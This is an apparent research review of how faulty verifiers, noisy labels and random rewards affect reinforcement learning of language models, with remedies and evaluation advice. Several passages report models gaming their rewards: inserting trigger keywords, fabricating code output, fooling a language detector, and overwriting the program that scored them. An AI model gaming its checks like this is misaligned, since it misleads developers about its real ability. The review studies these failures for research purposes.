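*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that depend on the response. The researchers trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced one fault at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier. Training ran for 500 steps, each with four rollouts on each of 64 new problems. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on unseen sums.

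| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct on every response | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
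| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both keywords guarantee the reward, but they lead to different behaviour. A model rewarded for "Certainly" puts the word at the start and then usually works through the sum correctly. Once nearly every response contains the word, all rewards in a group are equal, so learning stalls. A model rewarded for "python" writes code it can't run and then makes up the output. Training reinforces this habit until the model no longer does the arithmetic.

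Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. A negative value means the trigger tends to appear in worse responses. They trained OLMo with 51 three-word triggers, and the outcome depended on both this value and how common the trigger was at the start.

| Trigger | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
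|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was associated with bad answers about as strongly but was only half as common, and it became rarer during training because correct responses without it also earned rewards. A trigger that the policy never produces does no harm. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" and learned almost as if the verifier were correct.

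A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well training will go. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided version pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low. Training went better when the verifier rewarded a wrong answer less consistently. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the fault.

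False negatives did far less damage, even when they were extreme. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repeated English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject, no workaround is possible and the policy learns nothing in that subject.

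Models don't always learn to exploit weak tests. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, faulty MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20 points. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

In the single-problem experiments, a wrong label did the most harm when the model already tended to give that answer. Other researchers had built a much larger training set from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported that the model learned well from it. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked these answers and found that 16.4% were actually correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the matcher had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

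After removing these, Zhu and Kang had 12,769 problems with wrong labels. They trained the same model on mixtures of right and wrong labels for three passes, with 16 rollouts per problem. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. When all the labels were wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

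The model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as from the right ones, because it was already inclined to give those wrong answers. Its output also became less varied. Compared with its results before training, it still did better with one attempt per problem, but scored as much as 6.1 points lower with several attempts. This resembles the sharpening seen with majority votes, except that a stored label replaces the vote.

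Wrong labels can do harm even when they don't match the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. In the single-problem experiments, labels that didn't match any answer the model gave did less harm, perhaps because of the entropy loss in those runs.

### Why small datasets make errors worse

Repetition matters because many reward errors are tied to a particular problem and recur each time the policy visits it. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors at each visit, and these can cancel out. Suppose a policy visits 2,000 problems 25 times each, and each visit has a 20% chance of reversed rewards. On average, fewer than one problem would have reversed rewards on most of its visits. If the verifier instead has a permanent fault on 20% of the problems, 400 problems have reversed rewards on every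 visit.

This calculation shows why repetition should make permanent errors worse, but none of these experiments varied the number of repeats while keeping the wrong labels fixed. The closest evidence comes from the single-problem experiments, where one wrong label did damage.

A small set also provides fewer independent checks. If 10% of the labels in a large pool are wrong, a random set of 16 problems has an 81% chance of including at least one wrong label and a 7% chance of including four or more. Extra rollouts on the same problem help less than extra problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a matcher's failures on eight rollouts from the same group. By the formula for correlated judges, eight such verdicts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of the correlation. The correlation's effect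 on small-data training is inferred.

Verifiers often do worst on the problems that remain useful once the policy has mastered the rest. One model, verifying without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, rejecting half of its correct responses doubles the number of rollouts needed for each rewarded one. Researchers measured these rejection rates on fixed responses, so the effect on training is again inferred.

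Cheating also earns a larger advantage when honest successes are rare. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight fools the verifier. GRPO gives it an advantage of +0.77 if four of the others solve the problem honestly, and +2.65 if none do.

Experiments have linked scarce honest reward to cheating, though only where the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the policy tried to cheat, failed and gave up, then tried again later and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest reward was scarce. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems. A small dataset doesn't necessarily make honest reward scarce, since a few problems of medium difficulty can supply plenty of it.

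Demonstrations can introduce cheating as well. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the examples by true correctness removed the problem.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares ways to correct or supplement an unreliable reward. The figures for hand-corrected labels come from Zhu and Kang, those for occasional true checks from Egashira and colleagues, and the rest from Gupta and Joshi.

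| Remedy | Extra cost | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the update for known error rates | Estimating the rates | 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward | Fails on labels that match the model's mistakes |
| Send rejected answers to a small second verifier | 6% more time per step | 2.6 to 2.8 points | Unknown rate of false positives |
| Correct labels by hand | At least two people per example | 5.7 to 12.1 points | Fixes only the labels that people check |
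| Use a true verifier every tenth step | True checks on 10% of steps | Turned plateaus into delays | Did not prevent collapse |
| Use a true verifier every second step | True checks on 50% of steps | Prevented collapse | The policy kept using the trigger |
| Buy true labels for a chosen fifth of problems | Labels for 20% of problems | Prevented collapse in majority-vote training | A random fifth did not work |
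| Require a formal proof of the majority answer | Translation and proof search | About equal to true answers | Needs problems that can be put in formal language |

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to correct the update. The backward correction makes the average reward match the true one. A reward with this property is

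(r − a) / J

where r is the verifier's verdict. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so correct responses average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. If both error rates are 45%, J is 0.1 and the two values become 5.5 and −4.5. The average is still right, but individual updates are much noisier. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the correction has to come after it.

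The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. In a test with artificially added false negatives that depended on format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, a much larger gain than with real verifiers. Both corrections assume that all correct responses are equally likely to be rejected and that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted.

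Wrong labels violate that assumption because the errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates, and it still did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. When half of the labels were wrong, the forward correction and four other GRPO variants, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. Nobody has tested either correction on false positives that the policy can exploit.

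A second verifier can accept correct answers that a matcher rejects, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee much better training. In Gupta and Joshi's review, a model verifier that was far more accurate than a standard matcher improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A second verifier may also introduce false positives. In one experiment, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned model verifier, and its reward diverged from its true accuracy around step 450.

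Correcting labels is the best-supported remedy when the dataset is small. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them, which changed 372 examples (62%). They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters for ten passes on the original or corrected examples, and every model was more accurate with the corrected labels. BIRD has unusually many errors, so correcting a cleaner dataset would help less. A small team can check 600 examples but may not be able to check 50,000.

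An audit can start where errors are most likely. In one study, sampling 16 programs per task was enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the worst 18 suites removed about half of the false positives.

In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, occasional use of a true verifier worked even though most policies went on producing the trigger in every response. The faulty verifier then gave every rollout the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those steps and learned almost entirely from the true checks. With "python" as the trigger, the false reward damaged the policy before it reached this point unless true checks came every second step, and a developer who can run that many has largely solved the original shortage.

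When the policy's own majority vote supplies the labels, it makes sense to use the few true labels on problems where the vote is likely to be wrong. For 1,000 problems, the targeted approach in the table would need 200 true labels. Choosing 200 problems at random would use many of those labels where the vote is already right.

The formal proof check needs no human labels during training. A program translates the problem and its majority answer into Lean and searches for a proof. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but the translation may not match the original problem. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for this check, so roughly one accepted answer in six is wrong. These errors may do little harm because they don't consistently favour the model's own mistakes.

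## How to tell whether a small-data method has worked

Researchers usually judge a small-data method by whether the model scores higher on a benchmark after training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a higher score can prove little. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward. One of these ignored the answers and gave each rollout a 1 or a 0 at random.

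| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training on majority votes beat training on random rewards by only 5.7 points, and training on a single problem beat it by only 4.6. Random, wrong-answer and format rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models. Test-time voting and single-problem training also often failed to help these models, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama.

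### Clipping and existing habits

With random rewards, correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to be rewarded, so correct responses have an average advantage of zero. This is true even if the model is usually right, because most of the penalised responses are then correct, just like most of the rewarded ones. Any consistent direction in training must therefore come from something other than the reward.

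Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which here limits both increases and decreases in a token's probability to 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only block decreases. A token at 0.5 can reach either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. Over many updates, clipping would therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

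Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code and predict its output, since it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code. These were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also got a large gain without training, by making every response start with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised accuracy to 64.4%, but the same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code doesn't explain all the gains, because when responses containing code could no longer earn rewards, the wrong-answer reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500, though the format reward stopped helping.

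The evidence on clipping conflicts. Shao and colleagues' main runs without it did not reproduce the gain within 650 steps, though runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in their first version, from June 2025, but attributed the gain to clipping in the February 2026 revision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with similar settings. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse.

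Chen and colleagues also calculated that the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. This is weaker evidence than their experiment because the signal's random pushes partly cancel over many steps. Their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one-seventeenth as large could therefore match the random total after about 300 steps.

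### Contamination

Wu and colleagues argue that the model's training data already included problems from MATH-500. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The model also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, it completed none of the problems word for word. Training with random rewards might therefore help the model recall answers instead of working them out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar explanation.

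Qwen might simply be good at guessing how a text continues. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked this with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and found no consistent advantage for Qwen models. They also found signs of contamination in a newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Given 80% of each problem's text, it answered 58.2% of MATH-500 correctly but none of the 2025 AIME.

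These tests show that the model had probably seen the problems, but not that recall caused the gains. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Rewards based on the correct answer, with partial credit for close answers, produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and these faded on the longer expressions. But long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, so the novelty of the problems may not be the only reason random rewards failed.

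Shao and colleagues' results on newer competition problems also suggest contamination. Random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model's training data, the rewards that didn't use true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so these differences are uncertain.

### Model strength

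Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though it may also be contaminated. But the Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, because the researchers say the models behind this version also show signs of it on MATH-500.

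Their theory measures how much of the reward signal is lost. If c of the G rollouts in a group are correct, random rewards remove an average of

c(G − c) / G

from the total by which correct responses should exceed the group's average reward. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But true rewards would have supplied exactly the same amount, which leaves an average signal of zero for strong and weak models alike. The theory may explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

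### What newer evidence leaves open

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One version came from early in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses more carefully selected data. Random rewards raised its accuracy, initially 13.5%, by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four ended, on average, near the starting accuracy. Because the problems were new, recall of published test problems can't explain these gains. But the average gain exceeded 10 points for only three of the 12 mid-training versions, and one version lost an average of 11.8 points.

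Mao and colleagues then used the same rollouts, with the same random rewards, to train both this version and one from the end of pretraining. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the rollouts, while the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Chen and colleagues' theory can't account for the difference, because both versions trained on the same number of correct responses.

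In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Random tokens can't teach a model arithmetic, so training presumably made it better at using what it already knew. The researchers acknowledge that the change could be superficial.

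None of the three explanations covers all of these results. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the main studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The large differences between runs may also explain some of the disagreement about clipping.

### What average accuracy hides

Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, is averaged over problems, so a gain on one problem can hide a loss on another. Suppose a policy solves problem A 60% of the time and problem B 10% of the time. After training, it always solves A and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 35% to 50%, but average pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, falls from 91% to 50%. In the earlier majority-vote experiments, models lost the ability to solve many more problems than they learned to solve, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

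Losing variety matters most when a developer can check several attempts and keep the best, as with code that has tests. It also matters for further training, because GRPO can't learn from problems the policy no longer solves.

Accuracy can also rise because a model declines to answer less often. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. On a set of factual questions, the Instruct model left 2,492 unanswered and the reasoning model left 63. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A third model, trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't the only possible cause of the drop.

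### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Many studies compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If the original model matches the trained one when k is large, training has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

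Tu and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which this happened, along with theoretical work suggesting that training removes more solutions than it adds. Evidence from 2026 is consistent with this for some methods. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that intrinsic rewards amplify a model's existing preferences, and in experiments on very small models, training reinforced only actions that had already succeeded often enough.

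On the other side, Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers report solutions they couldn't get by sampling from the original model, with the largest gains where that model was weakest. Another 2025 method gives extra reward to correct but unlikely responses, and it improved theorem-proving results when the model had several attempts. A self-play method published in 2026 trains on model-written variations of problems, and its developers also report gains that extra sampling doesn't easily match.

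Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also provides some evidence of new ability. With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, although 16 is a small number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not do so. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, true rewards raised the score of OLMo 2, taken from the end of pretraining, from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points on average. The larger gain clearly depended on information about which answers were right, but Mao and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so the model may already have been able to solve many of the problems occasionally.

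The result of a pass@k comparison depends heavily on k. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true pass rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, so a later success doesn't prove a new ability. When k is very large, a model can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. CoT-pass@k reduces this problem by also checking the written reasoning, and Tu and colleagues report that it often shows larger gains from reinforcement learning than pass@k does. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

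The disagreement over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable may partly reflect different kinds of training. The best evidence for new abilities comes from long runs, varied problems and rewards designed to preserve unlikely solutions. Short training on a few problems is unlikely to produce new abilities, so its gains more likely come from greater reliability.

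### How narrow the evidence is

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results came from a single seed. The review covers errors in rewards, not small-data training in general, but the main experiments that trained models on single problems, with majority votes or through self-play also relied heavily on Qwen and mathematics.

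Evaluation settings can change a score by as much as some methods claim to improve it. Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same answer checker and sampling limits, averaging 32 attempts per question. On the 2024 AIME, the small model Open-RS3 scored 30.9%, compared with a reported 46.7%, while the model from *DAPO* scored 51.6%, compared with a reported 50.0%. Random seeds and sampling settings alone can shift results on a 30-question set like this one by three to five points.

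The starting score can be misleading too. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, substantially lowered the base models' accuracy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template mostly brought it to the level it had achieved without the template before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

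### A test for a claimed gain

Suppose a developer has 600 problems with checked answers and claims that training on 100 of them is enough. The following test would show whether the method works.

1. Set aside 400 problems for the final test and 100 for monitoring. All 500 should be newer than every model in the comparison. As a further check, give each model the first part of each problem and see whether it can complete the text. With 400 test problems, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 18 points for 30 problems.
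2. Train models from at least three families, such as Qwen, Llama and OLMo, with the same method.
3. Train each model again with random rewards, and once more with rewards for any readable answer. Also test the untrained model with its best prompt, including one with worked examples.
4. Give every training run the same number of rollouts. In the final test, use the same number of attempts, length limit and temperature for every model, and report pass@k for several values of k.
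5. Repeat every run with several seeds and report the average as well as the spread. Tu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, but random rewards may need more. If half of the runs improve sharply, as in Mao and colleagues' best case, three runs will miss the effect one time in eight.
6. Throughout training, record true accuracy on the 100 monitoring problems beside the training reward. Report the final model as well as the best saved version, and count the test problems that each model gained and lost.

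The claim that a small-data method worked is credible if the method beats the random-reward, format-reward and prompting baselines by more than the variation between seeds, in more than one model family. If it beats them only on Qwen, the evidence applies only to Qwen. If random rewards do just as well, the 100 checked answers added no measurable benefit, and a better prompt might achieve the same gain without any training.
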